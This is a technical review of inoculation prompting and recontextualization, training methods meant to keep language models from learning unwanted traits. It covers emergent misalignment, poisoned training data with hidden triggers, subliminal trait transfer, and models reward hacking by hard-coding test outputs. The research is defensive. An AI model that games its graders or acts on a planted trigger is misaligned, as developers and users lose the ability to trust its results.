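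Much of the general prompt's effect also depended on the word "malicious". "You are an evil assistant" and "You are evil" both protected less well. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the prompt works by accounting for the apparent intent behind the answers, since an evil assistant would have as much reason to plant a security hole as a malicious one. The difference surprised the researchers, who could not explain it but noted that their experiment with hidden preferences was similarly sensitive to single words.

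### Planted triggers

An attacker who can slip examples into a training set may try to plant a backdoor, a trigger that switches on bad behavior in a model that otherwise acts normally. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger. Tan and colleagues simulated this attack with 12,000 coding examples. Half had an odd string of characters in the user's message and insecure code in the response, and the other half had no string and secure code. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples gave misaligned answers to general questions only when the string was present, as in the similar experiment by Betley's team.

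The researchers then added a single system prompt to all 12,000 examples, as a defender would have to if they could not tell which examples were poisoned. They tried five prompts. The most detailed one, which described the assistant as malicious whenever the exact trigger appeared and as helpful and harmless otherwise, greatly weakened the trigger. So did a prompt that did not identify the string and described the assistant as malicious "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt". A third prompt also worked, although it mentioned neither malice nor the string and told the model only that it had some unusual behavior tied to an unusual token.

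The two prompts that didn't mention the trigger were the plain malicious-assistant sentence and one telling the model it was being fine-tuned to have an unusual behavior. Both were much less effective, probably because neither fits a dataset in which half the code is good. The researchers connect this result to earlier work by Betley and others, in which models with a backdoor tended to agree that their behavior depended on some unusual feature of the user's message. If a model can represent this fact about itself, stating it in the prompt may be enough to account for the poisoned examples.

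A defender can use the prompt without knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned, but must still guess the trigger's form. A strange string is the easiest case. An attacker could instead choose a common phrase or a topic, and a prompt about unusual tokens would describe that attack wrongly.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a more ordinary trigger, a request for answers in a distinctive format. Their data mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography (his favorite composer, for example, is Wagner), and all 90 questions asked for that format. After training without an inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for the format. They then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt that mentioned neither Hitler nor the format: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without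 the prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time, but in one the inoculation failed altogether.

Broad misalignment fell less. Excluding the failed run, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 6% of general questions when the format was present, compared with 11% after plain training. In every run, a second inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a famous twentieth-century person might, stopped the model from claiming to be Hitler. That prompt matches the content of the answers more closely, but someone who had not already noticed the pattern would be unlikely to write it.

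### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect by instructing GPT-4.1 to love owls and having it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists without the instruction. After this training, the rate at which the model named the owl as its favorite animal rose from about 10% to 25%.

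Adding "You really love owls" to the training prompts prevented the increase. So did a prompt telling the model that it hated owls, but a prompt about loving birds, which left out the word "owl", did nothing. The researchers think that training on the numbers makes the model more likely to produce that word, rather than teaching it to like the animal. This agrees with work by Amir Zur and colleagues, who found that telling a model to love owls also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely, because the model represents them similarly to "owl". Those tokens then appear more often in the lists of numbers.

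Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary. The method also has an obvious gap as a defense, because someone looking at lists of numbers couldn't guess that the prompt should contain the word "owl", and the more general prompt failed.

### Models pretrained on curated text

All of these experiments began with models that companies had pretrained in the usual way. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead varied how much of the pretraining text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. On one set of questions, adding text about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, while adding text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding good examples helped far more than filtering out bad ones.

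There was some reason to worry that this method and inoculation would interfere with each other. An inoculation prompt usually protects better when it brings out the unwanted behavior more strongly during training, and a model that has read thousands of accounts of well-behaved AI may be harder to get to act maliciously. A researcher working on the combination raised this concern in *Inoculation prompting open questions and my research* (2026) and added that serious interference would be a reason for pessimism about inoculation in general.

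*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation prompting on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two pretrained on curated text and one on unfiltered text. Without inoculation, fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment in 6.6% to 7.3% of answers. With the strongest inoculation prompt, the rates fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, a reduction of at least 95% in every model.

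To check for interference, the researchers used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test asks whether two effects differ, and failing to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effects differ by at least some chosen margin, and requires the data to rule this out. Let D₁ be the number of percentage points by which inoculation lowers misalignment in a model with curated pretraining, and D₂ the same for the unfiltered model. With a margin of 3 points, the test has to reject both D₁ − D₂ ≤ −3 and D₁ − D₂ ≥ 3, leaving

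−3 < D₁ − D₂ < 3.

The models passed at all three strengths of inoculation prompt. However, the 3-point margin is generous when the whole effect is only about 7 points, because the models could still pass if curated pretraining removed two fifths of inoculation's benefit. For the strongest prompt, the misalignment rates themselves are better evidence. Their 95% confidence intervals after inoculation all lie below 0.7%, so interference could account for almost no misalignment. For the weaker prompts, moderate interference remains possible.

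The starting rates were similar, so curated pretraining alone had made little difference to emergent misalignment. This agrees with the description of Tice's results in *Inoculation prompting open questions and my research*. The experiment therefore gives developers a reason to use both methods, each for its own purpose, but no evidence that combining them protects against emergent misalignment better than inoculation alone.

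The researchers also tested the inoculated models with the inoculation prompt in place, and some of the protection remained. If training had merely taught the models to misbehave whenever they saw that prompt, restoring it should have removed all of the protection.

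## Why permission in the prompt changes what is learned

An inoculation prompt does not change the training answers, but it changes how the model behaves once the prompt is removed. Researchers have proposed three explanations. More than one can be true of the same training run, but they lead to different predictions about which prompts will work and what else the model will fail to learn.

### Expectation, character and triggers

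Both original groups favor an expectation explanation, in which training has little to change because the prompt already makes the model cheat. Tan and colleagues describe the prompt as making the training answers less surprising to the model.

The character explanation extends what Betley's team suggested about the educational dataset. Training answers are evidence of what the assistant is normally like, but they are much weaker evidence if the prompt asked for insecure code or told the model to play a villain. Statisticians call this explaining away. A wet lawn is evidence that it rained, but weaker evidence if the sprinkler has been on.

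According to the trigger explanation, the wording of the prompt hardly matters. The model learns everything in the training answers as a habit tied to the training prompt, and the habit weakens when that prompt is removed. An unrelated sentence, such as one about honey, would then protect the model as well as a request to cheat would.

| | Expectation | Character | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt has to do | Bring out the behavior before training | Account for the behavior | Appear in every training example |
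| A fixed but irrelevant prompt | Does not protect | Does not protect | Protects |
| Wanted traits in the same answers | Survive, unless the prompt brings them out too | Survive | Weaken along with the unwanted ones |
| Many rewordings instead of one prompt | Protect about as well | Protect about as well | Protect much less |

The expectation and character explanations are hard to tell apart because a request for bad behavior usually both elicits the behavior and excuses it. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a way to elicit the behavior without excusing it.

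### A formula for what training adds

Wichers and colleagues turned the expectation explanation into a small mathematical model. It describes the level of one trait, such as sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after training with an inoculation prompt:

- T(before, neutral) is the level in the original model under a neutral prompt.
- T(before, inoculated) is the level in the original model when the inoculation prompt is present.
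- T(after, neutral) and T(after, inoculated) are the same two measurements after training.
- O is the training signal (the O stands for oversight), and T*(O) is the level of the trait that satisfies it best. In supervised fine-tuning, this is roughly the level in the training answers.
- k is the share of training's effect that carries over from the inoculation prompt to the neutral one.

Written out, the definition of k is

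k = [T(after, neutral) − T(before, neutral)] / [T(after, inoculated) − T(before, inoculated)].

If k is 1, training changes the trait equally under both prompts. If k is 0, nothing carries over.

The model assumes that training continues until the answers match the training signal as closely as they can under the prompt used in training. This means that T(after, inoculated) = T*(O), whatever the inoculation prompt says. Multiplying out the definition of k and making this substitution gives

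T(after, neutral) − T(before, neutral) = k[T*(O) − T(before, inoculated)].

The bracket on the right shows the gap that training has to close. When a prompt elicits the trait more strongly before training, the gap is smaller, and the model shows less of the trait without the prompt after training.

The formula also assumes that k is about the same across prompts and traits. Without this assumption, it would predict nothing, because one could choose k afterwards to fit almost any result. Wichers and colleagues call this their strongest assumption and note that k also depends on the scale used to measure the trait. They expect k to be between 0 and 1 in many cases, since what a model learns under one prompt often transfers imperfectly to another. They kept their inoculation prompts simple to help this transfer.

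As an invented example, suppose that k is 0.9 and that a model scores 5 for sycophancy before training. The training answers score 95, and the inoculation prompt raises the untrained model's score to 80. Training then has to close a gap of 15 points, of which 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 carry over to the neutral prompt, so the trained model scores 5 + 13.5 = 18.5 with that prompt. The table compares this result with those for other prompts.

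| Prompt used in training (illustrative) | Sycophancy it elicits beforehand | Gap to close | Sycophancy after training, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neutral prompt itself | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 5 | 90 | 86 |
| The inoculation prompt above | 80 | 15 | 18.5 |
| A prompt that matches the training answers | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| A prompt that overshoots them | 100 | −5 | 0.5 |

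In the first row, the model is trained and used with the same prompt, so the full effect of training carries over. In the last row, the prompt elicits more sycophancy than the training answers contain, so training makes the model less sycophantic than it was before.

The same formula applies to traits the developer wants. Suppose the answers also score 90 for empathy, and the untrained model scores 10. If the inoculation prompt has no effect on empathy, the trained model reaches 10 + 0.9 × 80 = 82. But if the prompt happens to raise the untrained model's score to 70, it also inoculates the model against empathy. Training then has only 20 points left to add, and the trained model reaches 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28.

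For the model to keep all 90 points of empathy, the prompt would have to lower its empathy score to about 1 before training in this example. If k were only 0.5, the score would have to fall to −70, which is impossible on this scale. A prompt can therefore fully suppress the unwanted trait and still reduce the wanted one. A developer who tests candidate prompts before training should measure both traits and look for a prompt that elicits much of the unwanted trait but little of the wanted one.

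### Playful, brief and empathetic answers

Wichers and colleagues checked the formula in an experiment where they chose the traits. They took 3,372 instructions that people had written on the web and kept half for testing. They told GPT-4.1 mini to answer the other half while showing two traits at once, such as playfulness and brevity, and then fine-tuned the same model on these answers. The neutral prompt ended with "Write a response", and the inoculation prompt added one adjective, as in "Write a brief response".

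When playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one, the inoculated model became almost as playful as one trained with the neutral prompt and picked up almost none of the brevity. In another test, empathy was the wanted trait and playfulness the unwanted one. Inoculation again kept out playfulness, but the model also failed to learn empathy.

The formula predicts this difference. Asking for a brief answer does not make the answer especially playful, but a playful answer also tends to be warm. Asking for playfulness had therefore already raised empathy before training began, as in the example where empathy reached only 28.

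In one case, the experiment's prompt also overshot, eliciting more of a trait than the training answers contained, so the trait fell during training. In other cases, an instruction lowered a trait before training, so the model had more of it to learn.

The researchers tested whether k is constant by using two sets of training answers, with two inoculation prompts for each, and measuring eight traits, including some that no prompt mentioned, such as skepticism and optimism. In these 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower where training had a large effect. The results support the formula well, but the conditions were favorable. The two prompts differed by one word, and the same model wrote the training answers, was trained on them and graded the results.

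### The same result from rewards

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, arrive at a similar formula by considering how rewards change a model's probabilities. For an answer y to a user's message x, they compare two probabilities that the model assigns before training:

A(x, y) = log p(y | x, inoculation prompt) − log p(y | x, neutral prompt).

A is large when the inoculation prompt makes the answer much more likely. Let r be the reward that a flawed training signal gives the answer under the neutral prompt. When the model trains on the same answers with the inoculation prompt, the reward that remains to change it is

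r − βA,

apart from a term that is the same for every answer to x. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point.

Suppose a cheating answer has a probability of 0.1% under the neutral prompt and 10% under the inoculation prompt, and the training signal favors a probability of 50%. Ordinary training then has to make the answer 500 times as likely, while training with the inoculation prompt has to make it only five times as likely.

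Bhalla and colleagues also call this explaining away, but in their formula a prompt explains an answer by making it more probable, whether or not it says anything about intentions. The character explanation might then be a special case of the expectation explanation. If a model treats malice as one of the things that make insecure code likely, a prompt that supplies the malice already makes that code more probable, so training has to raise its probability less.

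The derivation assumes that the traits in an answer are statistically independent, but playfulness and empathy are not. It also describes how much the model has left to learn, but not how well what it learns transfers when the prompt is removed, which k represents in the earlier formula.

The researchers compared inoculation with other ways of removing the incentive to learn a trait. They rewrote about 5% of a training set to show traits such as overconfidence or formality, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the planted traits, as did steering the model's activations toward the trait during training and subtracting a score for the trait directly from the reward. Subtracting the score leaves the prompt unchanged and doesn't give the model permission to show the trait, so removing the incentive can be enough.

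### When the prompt cannot elicit the behavior

If the expectation explanation is right, a prompt that fails to elicit a behavior should also fail to stop the model from learning it. *Inoculation Adapters* tested this with a skill the model lacked. The training answers were in French, written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word seven places, the second eight, and so on, so that "bonjour" becomes "iwwtzge". The aim was to teach French without the cipher. No instruction could make the model use the cipher before training, and an inoculation prompt did not stop the model from learning it.

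The researchers added two more cases of this kind, one on hate speech with a model that refused to write any when asked, and one on sycophancy with a base model that followed instructions unreliably. In all three cases, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods they compared.

They then supplied the behavior in another way, by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They attached the adapter to the model while it learned the task and removed it afterwards. This worked well in all three cases. The adapter also lowered the model's error on the task data at the start of training, as we would expect if it supplied part of the behavior that the model would otherwise have to learn.

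The Qwen 2 base model is an exception, since some prompts protected it from reward hacking without eliciting any beforehand. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke later rechecked the link between elicitation and protection in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* and concluded that elicitation predicts protection well but cannot explain every result.

### Alice speaks in capitals, Bob speaks Spanish

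In Tan's experiment with capitalized Spanish, inoculation held back the Spanish but not the capitals. The learning curves fit the expectation explanation and count against the idea that the prompt acts only as a trigger. A trigger should have held back both traits, because the same prompt accompanied both in every example.

Tan's group then tested whether a prompt could work through an association the model had only just learned. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals under the system prompt "You are Alice", in Spanish under "You are Bob", and in ordinary English under "You are a helpful assistant". They then trained this model on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of the two names as the inoculation prompt. Neither name is inherently related to languages or capitals, so any selective effect had to come from the associations learned in the first round of training.

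"You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The results for "You are Alice" were weaker. That prompt should have suppressed capitals and let the model learn ordinary Spanish, and the results did move in that direction. But the average log probability of uncapitalized Spanish answers leveled off at around −5, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1%, so such answers remained rare.

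The difference would make sense if "You are Alice" elicited capitals less reliably than "You are Bob" elicited Spanish, but Tan and colleagues call the effect inconsistent and don't explain it. The Bob result still shows that a prompt can work without requesting or permitting a trait, if the model has learned to associate the prompt with the trait.

### Does the model need an excuse?

The educational dataset is the best evidence for the character explanation, but it is confounded. Its messages asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, so they made writing such code both more likely and more innocent.

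Other results show that inoculation can work without an excuse. An adapter contains no statement about what is allowed, yet it works in cases where prompts fail. In the experiment with lists of numbers, the prompt about hating owls protected the model even though it did not explain a love of owls, presumably by making the word "owl" more likely. These results do not rule out the character explanation for emergent misalignment, where the unwanted change really is a change of character.

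Both explanations imply that a prompt protects only against the behavior it covers. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to hack the test cases, paired with a training answer that insults the user. The prompt doesn't account for the insult, so the model may well learn to be insulting.

Mallen, a co-author of Wichers's paper, uses this point to suggest why general prompts might work better in on-policy reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. When a model that normally behaves well cheats under an inoculation prompt, the prompt is probably the reason, so rewarding the answer is likely to strengthen the connection between that prompt and cheating. In supervised fine-tuning, the prompt did not cause the cheating in the training data, and a vague prompt may not match it. A vague prompt may also be a poor match in recontextualization, because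 the model cheats before it sees the permissive prompt. Mallen offers this as a hypothesis and calls for experiments to test it.

### A habit tied to the training prompt

Riché and Warncke raise the most serious objection to the early results. If every training example contains the same system prompt, the model may learn to show all its new traits mainly with that prompt. Every one of those traits will then be weaker when researchers test the model with a different prompt. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization. They define a trait as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is substantially stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it.

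An inoculated model is always trained with one prompt and tested with another. If the comparison model is trained and tested with the same neutral prompt, a difference between the two models can result from the change of prompt rather than from what the inoculation prompt says.

Riché and Warncke reran seven setups from the two 2025 papers, adding irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The table shows how they rated the evidence for two effects that conditionalization would produce. Where the unwanted trait is broad misalignment, the narrow bad habit stands in for a skill as the "wanted" trait.

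| Setup | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Irrelevant prompts weaken some traits | Inoculation prompts weaken both traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles | For example, French | For example, playfulness | Strong | Strong |
| Capitalized Spanish | Either one | The other | No, they strengthened the traits | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | The bad advice | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong |
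| Insecure code | The insecure code | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Reward hacking | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong |
| Python problems | Hard-coded answers | Broad misalignment | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Reddit replies | Persuasiveness | Toxicity | Moderate | Moderate |

The pairs of styles closely resemble Wichers's own test of the formula, but the results were very different. In one case, the answers were playful and in French, and the inoculation prompt asked only for a playful response. This fixed prompt suppressed the French as well, though playfulness has no obvious connection with French. Irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits, partly or completely. The effect depended on how much the prompt changed between training and testing. When the researchers also removed a bland opening line from the test prompt ("Give a response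 to the following message:"), both irrelevant and inoculation prompts suppressed both traits entirely.

In two additional experiments, the researchers added a second, desirable trait, citing sources, to the medical answers and the Reddit replies. Inoculation did not reduce the citations and appeared to increase them. The researchers suspect that misalignment or toxicity had been interfering with the citations, so this is weak evidence that inoculation spares unrelated traits.

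### What happens when the prompt varies

If a fixed sentence acts as a trigger, varying the sentence should weaken the trigger. Riché and Warncke therefore replaced the single inoculation prompt with rewordings that kept the meaning. They usually wrote several thousand, and in the smaller datasets they used each at most twice.

For the pairs of styles, the results were what a developer would want. When French was wanted and capitals were unwanted, a single prompt almost eliminated both, while varied prompts restored the French and still held back the capitals. The same happened when poetic writing was wanted and skepticism was unwanted. For French and playfulness, varied prompts restored most of the French, and playfulness rose slightly.

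Elsewhere, rewording the prompt usually brought back the unwanted trait too. In the capitalized Spanish data, it restored the wanted trait but also some of the trait the prompt was meant to remove. In the medical data, it restored most of the narrow habit and left only slight protection against broad misalignment. It removed most of the protection on *School of Reward Hacks* and all of it on insecure code. Grant's group saw a similar tradeoff with their set of three instructions.

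The formula helps to make sense of these results, although Riché and Warncke do not use it in this way. The expectation explanation concerns the gap in the bracket, whereas the trigger explanation amounts to a low value of k for every trait. Take the invented numbers from before, with an inoculation prompt that elicits sycophancy but leaves empathy alone:

| Illustrative case | Sycophancy (unwanted) | Empathy (wanted) |
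|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant prompt, k = 0.2 | 23 | 26 |
| Inoculation prompt, k = 0.2 | 8 | 26 |
| Inoculation prompt, k = 0.9 | 18.5 | 82 |

With k at 0.2, even an irrelevant prompt appears to protect the model, but the model also loses the wanted trait. If rewording the prompt raises k to 0.9, empathy recovers almost fully, while sycophancy rises only a little because the model learns so little of it when trained with the prompt. The pairs of styles show this pattern.

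The emergent misalignment experiments did not show this pattern, because the misalignment came back when the prompts varied. In terms of the formula, the prompts must have left a large gap, and most of the apparent protection came from a low k. The rewordings may also have elicited the behavior less strongly than the original sentence. Either way, these results look more like the effect of a trigger than inoculation.

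Riché and Warncke acknowledge that rewording the prompt is not a perfect test. They think inoculation works when a model quickly ties the unwanted trait to the prompt, more tightly than it ties the wanted one, which reduces the need to learn the unwanted trait in general. Varying the words could slow this down and so weaken protection, even if the protection never depended on an accidental trigger. Rewording also leaves some patterns fixed, since the prompts still share a meaning and the markers around a system prompt stay the same whatever it contains.

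### How much of the effect is a trigger?

The 2025 papers did not fully settle this question. Tan's placebo prompt gave no protection, but Wichers's irrelevant instructions, though much less effective than relevant ones, may still have had some effect. Riché and Warncke think the published findings are right about the direction of the effect but overstate its size by an amount they could not determine.

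The two bodies of evidence also differ in strength. Wichers and colleagues averaged most of their results over at least five training runs, whereas Riché and Warncke did only one run per condition and failed to reproduce the Python experiment. Riché and Warncke's results on irrelevant prompts vary so much between setups that one run of each isn't enough to tell which differences are real.

Even so, the disagreement over k may come from dataset size. Wichers and colleagues found values near 1 after training GPT-4.1 mini on about 1,700 examples. Riché and Warncke trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 examples for their pairs of styles, and found that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew. Longer training with one fixed sentence may give the model more opportunity to tie everything it learns to that sentence. However, Riché and Warncke saw no clear trend with dataset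 size for capitalized Spanish, so this is only a possibility.

In an experiment by Alex Cloud, described in a reply to Mallen, the inoculation prompt acted almost purely as a trigger. A model trained to do evil things only when the prompt was present behaved normally without it. With the prompt, the model was more broadly misaligned than one trained on the evil data alone, and a random string worked about as well as a meaningful instruction. The commenter who wrote the reply calls this "fake" inoculation and warns that skills learned under such a prompt are also unlikely to transfer to contexts without it, because they depend on the same trigger as the misconduct.

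The insecure code experiment on GPT-4.1 looks different, because the narrow habit of writing insecure code outlasted the broad misconduct. A trigger that affected all traits equally would have weakened both, but some traits may be more sensitive than others to a change of prompt. A reader had noticed the same unevenness with irrelevant prompts, and one of the researchers behind the conditionalization experiments suggested in reply that a change of prompt first weakens behavior that is only a distant consequence of the training data. Broad misalignment is such a consequence, while the insecure code is in the data itself. If this is right, a narrow habit can survive while the broad misconduct disappears even when the prompt is irrelevant, so its survival is weak evidence of real inoculation.

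In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, some protection remained when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, which is better evidence against the idea that the prompt is only a trigger. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behavior put the model in an internal state close to that of training, a correlation that fits a habit tied to context. The most likely explanation is that most inoculated models have learned less of the unwanted trait and have also tied some of what they did learn to the prompt.

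The proportions probably differ with the model, the data and the wording, so they have to be measured in each case. Riché and Warncke recommend training extra comparison models with irrelevant prompts. They also recommend using three unrelated system prompts, one for the ordinary training run, one for the inoculated run and one for testing both. Both models are then tested with a prompt they weren't trained on, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to the change of prompt.

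## Recontextualization: generating under one prompt and training under another

In supervised fine-tuning, the answers exist before training begins, so developers can choose only the prompt that goes with them. Reinforcement learning uses a prompt twice, once when the model writes its answers and again when training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally use the same prompt both times, but they can use different ones.

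Wichers and colleagues proposed using this freedom for inoculation but left the idea for future work. The model would answer the ordinary prompt x, and training would then pair the answer with x′, which requests the unwanted behavior. Azarbal and colleagues published recontextualization the same month, and later papers describe it in slightly different ways. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, describe it as applying the inoculation prompt only when updating the model, not when generating answers. That description would include Wichers and colleagues' proposal. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, add that the prompt used to generate answers discourages misbehavior.

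### One round of training

For a coding task with a single test, a round of recontextualization goes as follows:

1. The developer adds an instruction against cheating to the task, such as "Write a general solution, and do not hard-code the expected output."
2. The model writes several answers to this prompt.
3. The grader scores them. It has the same flaw as before, so a hard-coded function that passes the test gets full marks.
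4. The developer replaces the instruction with one that permits hard-coding, leaving the answers and scores unchanged.
5. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the low-scoring ones less likely, given the permissive prompt.

In the next round, the updated model generates responses under the strict prompt again. Users of the finished model send ordinary prompts with neither instruction. The strict instruction is meant to reduce the number of exploits, and the permissive one is meant to limit what the model learns from those that still occur.

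### Four ways to pair the prompts

| Prompt for generating | Prompt for training | Exploits sampled | What a successful exploit reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Those the model finds unprompted | Cheating on ordinary prompts |
| Permissive | Permissive | Many, from the start | Cheating with permission, by a model that had permission |
| Neutral | Permissive | At first, as many as in ordinary training | Cheating with permission, by a model that had none |
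| Discouraging | Permissive | Fewest | Cheating with permission, by a model that had instructions not to |

When the generation and training prompts are both neutral, recontextualization is just ordinary reinforcement learning. Exploits may be rare at first, but each successful one makes cheating more likely on the prompts users will send, so later rounds contain more of it.

When both prompts permit cheating, recontextualization is inoculation prompting applied directly to reinforcement learning. The model cheats often, and the developer hopes that it will cheat only when permitted. Results vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing the prompt almost eliminated the cheating. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues still found cheating in 23.3% of answers, compared with 41.8% after standard training.

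Generating answers under a permissive prompt also leaves fewer honest answers to learn from. Many training programs score each answer relative to others for the same task, so if every answer cheats and passes, all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Ward and colleagues had a similar problem with their method, which confines what the model learns from detected exploits to a set of removable weights. In some settings, the model came to produce only exploits while those weights were attached, so there were no honest answers to reinforce.

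Generating under a neutral prompt avoids encouraging exploits, and a discouraging prompt should reduce them further. With either prompt, exploits become more common in later rounds only to the extent that what the model learns under the permissive prompt carries over to the generating prompt. The ability to do the task without exploits also has to carry over to the prompts users send, since the model is trained under one they never send.

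The mismatch also matters because a model that cheats against instructions may do so differently from one that has permission. It might choose a subtler exploit, or write in its reasoning that it knows the shortcut is forbidden and will take it anyway. A prompt that permits hard-coding explains the hard-coded value but not the defiance. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's earlier experiment, in which training on honest answers still increased hacking, suggests that such reasoning can matter. A developer could try discarding answers that are very unlikely under the permissive prompt, although this would also discard some honest ones.

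### Why the changed update is off-policy

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in the direction

U = E[a(y) ∇ log p(y | x)], with y drawn from p(· | x).

E stands for the average over sampled answers, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that most increases the log probability of y. The advantage a(y) is positive for answers that score above average and negative for those that score below. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this form of the GRPO update, after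 leaving out the terms that limit how far training moves the model.

This direction raises the expected reward, Σ p(y | x) r(y), where r(y) is the reward. Because ∇p = p ∇ log p, the gradient of that sum is

Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇ log p(y | x).

Sampling answers from the model supplies the factor p(y | x) automatically, since likely answers appear more often. Subtracting the average reward reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

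Now let g be the generating prompt and t the training prompt. Recontextualization uses

U′ = E[a(y) ∇ log p(y | t)], with y drawn from p(· | g).

Sampling now supplies the factor p(y | g), but the gradient of the expected reward under t requires p(y | t). To make up the difference, a developer would have to multiply each answer's contribution by the ratio

w(y) = p(y | t) / p(y | g).

This correction is called importance sampling. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when the model that generates the answers and the model being trained assign the same probabilities, the ratio is 1 and the update is on-policy. Off-policy updates usually happen because an older version of the model wrote the answers. In recontextualization, the update is off-policy even when the weights are identical, because changing the prompt changes the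 probabilities.

Including w would defeat the purpose of the method. On average, the corrected update equals the update from both generating and training under the permissive prompt, so the few exploits would together count as heavily as the many that the permissive prompt would have produced. Without w, the update resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, where the model learns to imitate the high-scoring ones and avoid the rest. It does not follow the gradient of expected reward under either prompt.

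When g is neutral and t is the inoculation prompt, log w is the quantity A in Bhalla and colleagues' formula. It measures how much more likely the inoculation prompt makes an answer, so the update is furthest off-policy for the exploits whose likelihood the prompt raises most.

Researchers who give models hints during training use the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. When a model fails a math problem on every attempt, Tang and colleagues show it its own wrong answers as a hint, let it try again, and train it on any correct solutions with the hint removed. They want the ability to carry over to ordinary prompts, so they include the ratio, with the hint only in the denominator, and report that this correction was necessary. *Beacon* (2026) uses the same ratio for visual reasoning. The correction suits these researchers because they want the model to earn as much reward as possible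 under the training prompt, whereas in recontextualization the easiest way to earn that reward is to cheat.

### Five exploits or sixty

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a coding task, of which 5 would be exploits under the discouraging prompt and 60 under the permissive one. Every exploit passes the test, as do 40% of the honest answers. Answers that pass get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

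| Generating prompt (illustrative) | Exploits | Honest, passed | Honest, failed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | 5 | 38 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Permissive | 60 | 16 | 24 | 0.76 |

The advantage here is the reward minus the average, without GRPO's division. Under the discouraging prompt, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.57, so the total is 5 × 0.57 = 2.85 for the exploits and 38 × 0.57 = 21.66 for the honest successes. Under the permissive prompt, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.24, so the total is 60 × 0.24 = 14.4 for the exploits and 3.84 for the honest successes. The exploits' share of the positive reinforcement is about 12% under the discouraging prompt and 79% under the permissive one.

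If every exploit has the same ratio, w is 0.60/0.05 = 12 for an exploit and 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42 for an honest answer. With these weights, the 5 exploits count as 60 and the 95 honest answers as 40, as under the permissive prompt. But the estimate is much less reliable because it depends heavily on a few answers. If the model produces 3 exploits in one batch and 7 in the next, their combined weight goes from 36 to 84. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 14, so the 100 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as one from 14 answers sampled under the permissive prompt.

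Real ratios can be far more extreme because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the permissive prompt makes each of 500 tokens just 2% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 20,000. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) reports unstable gradients in two earlier methods that train on outside guidance and attributes them to large weights of this kind. Tang and colleagues limit the problem by replacing w with w/(w + γ), where γ is a positive constant, so no weight can exceed 1.

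GRPO implementations usually compute a ratio of new to old probabilities for each token and clip it, so a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes a limit. In recontextualization, if the old probabilities are the ones recorded during generation, the ratio also includes the effect of changing the prompt. Clipping then removes the rewarded tokens that the permissive training prompt makes more likely by the largest factor. To avoid this, the developer can recompute the old probabilities under the permissive prompt, so that every ratio starts at 1.

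Omitting w has its own risk, because training can keep penalizing failed honest answers after they have become very rare under the permissive prompt. In on-policy training, the model gradually stops producing answers that training has made unlikely, so the penalties stop. In recontextualization, the model can keep producing failed honest answers under the strict prompt, and training continues to lower their probability.

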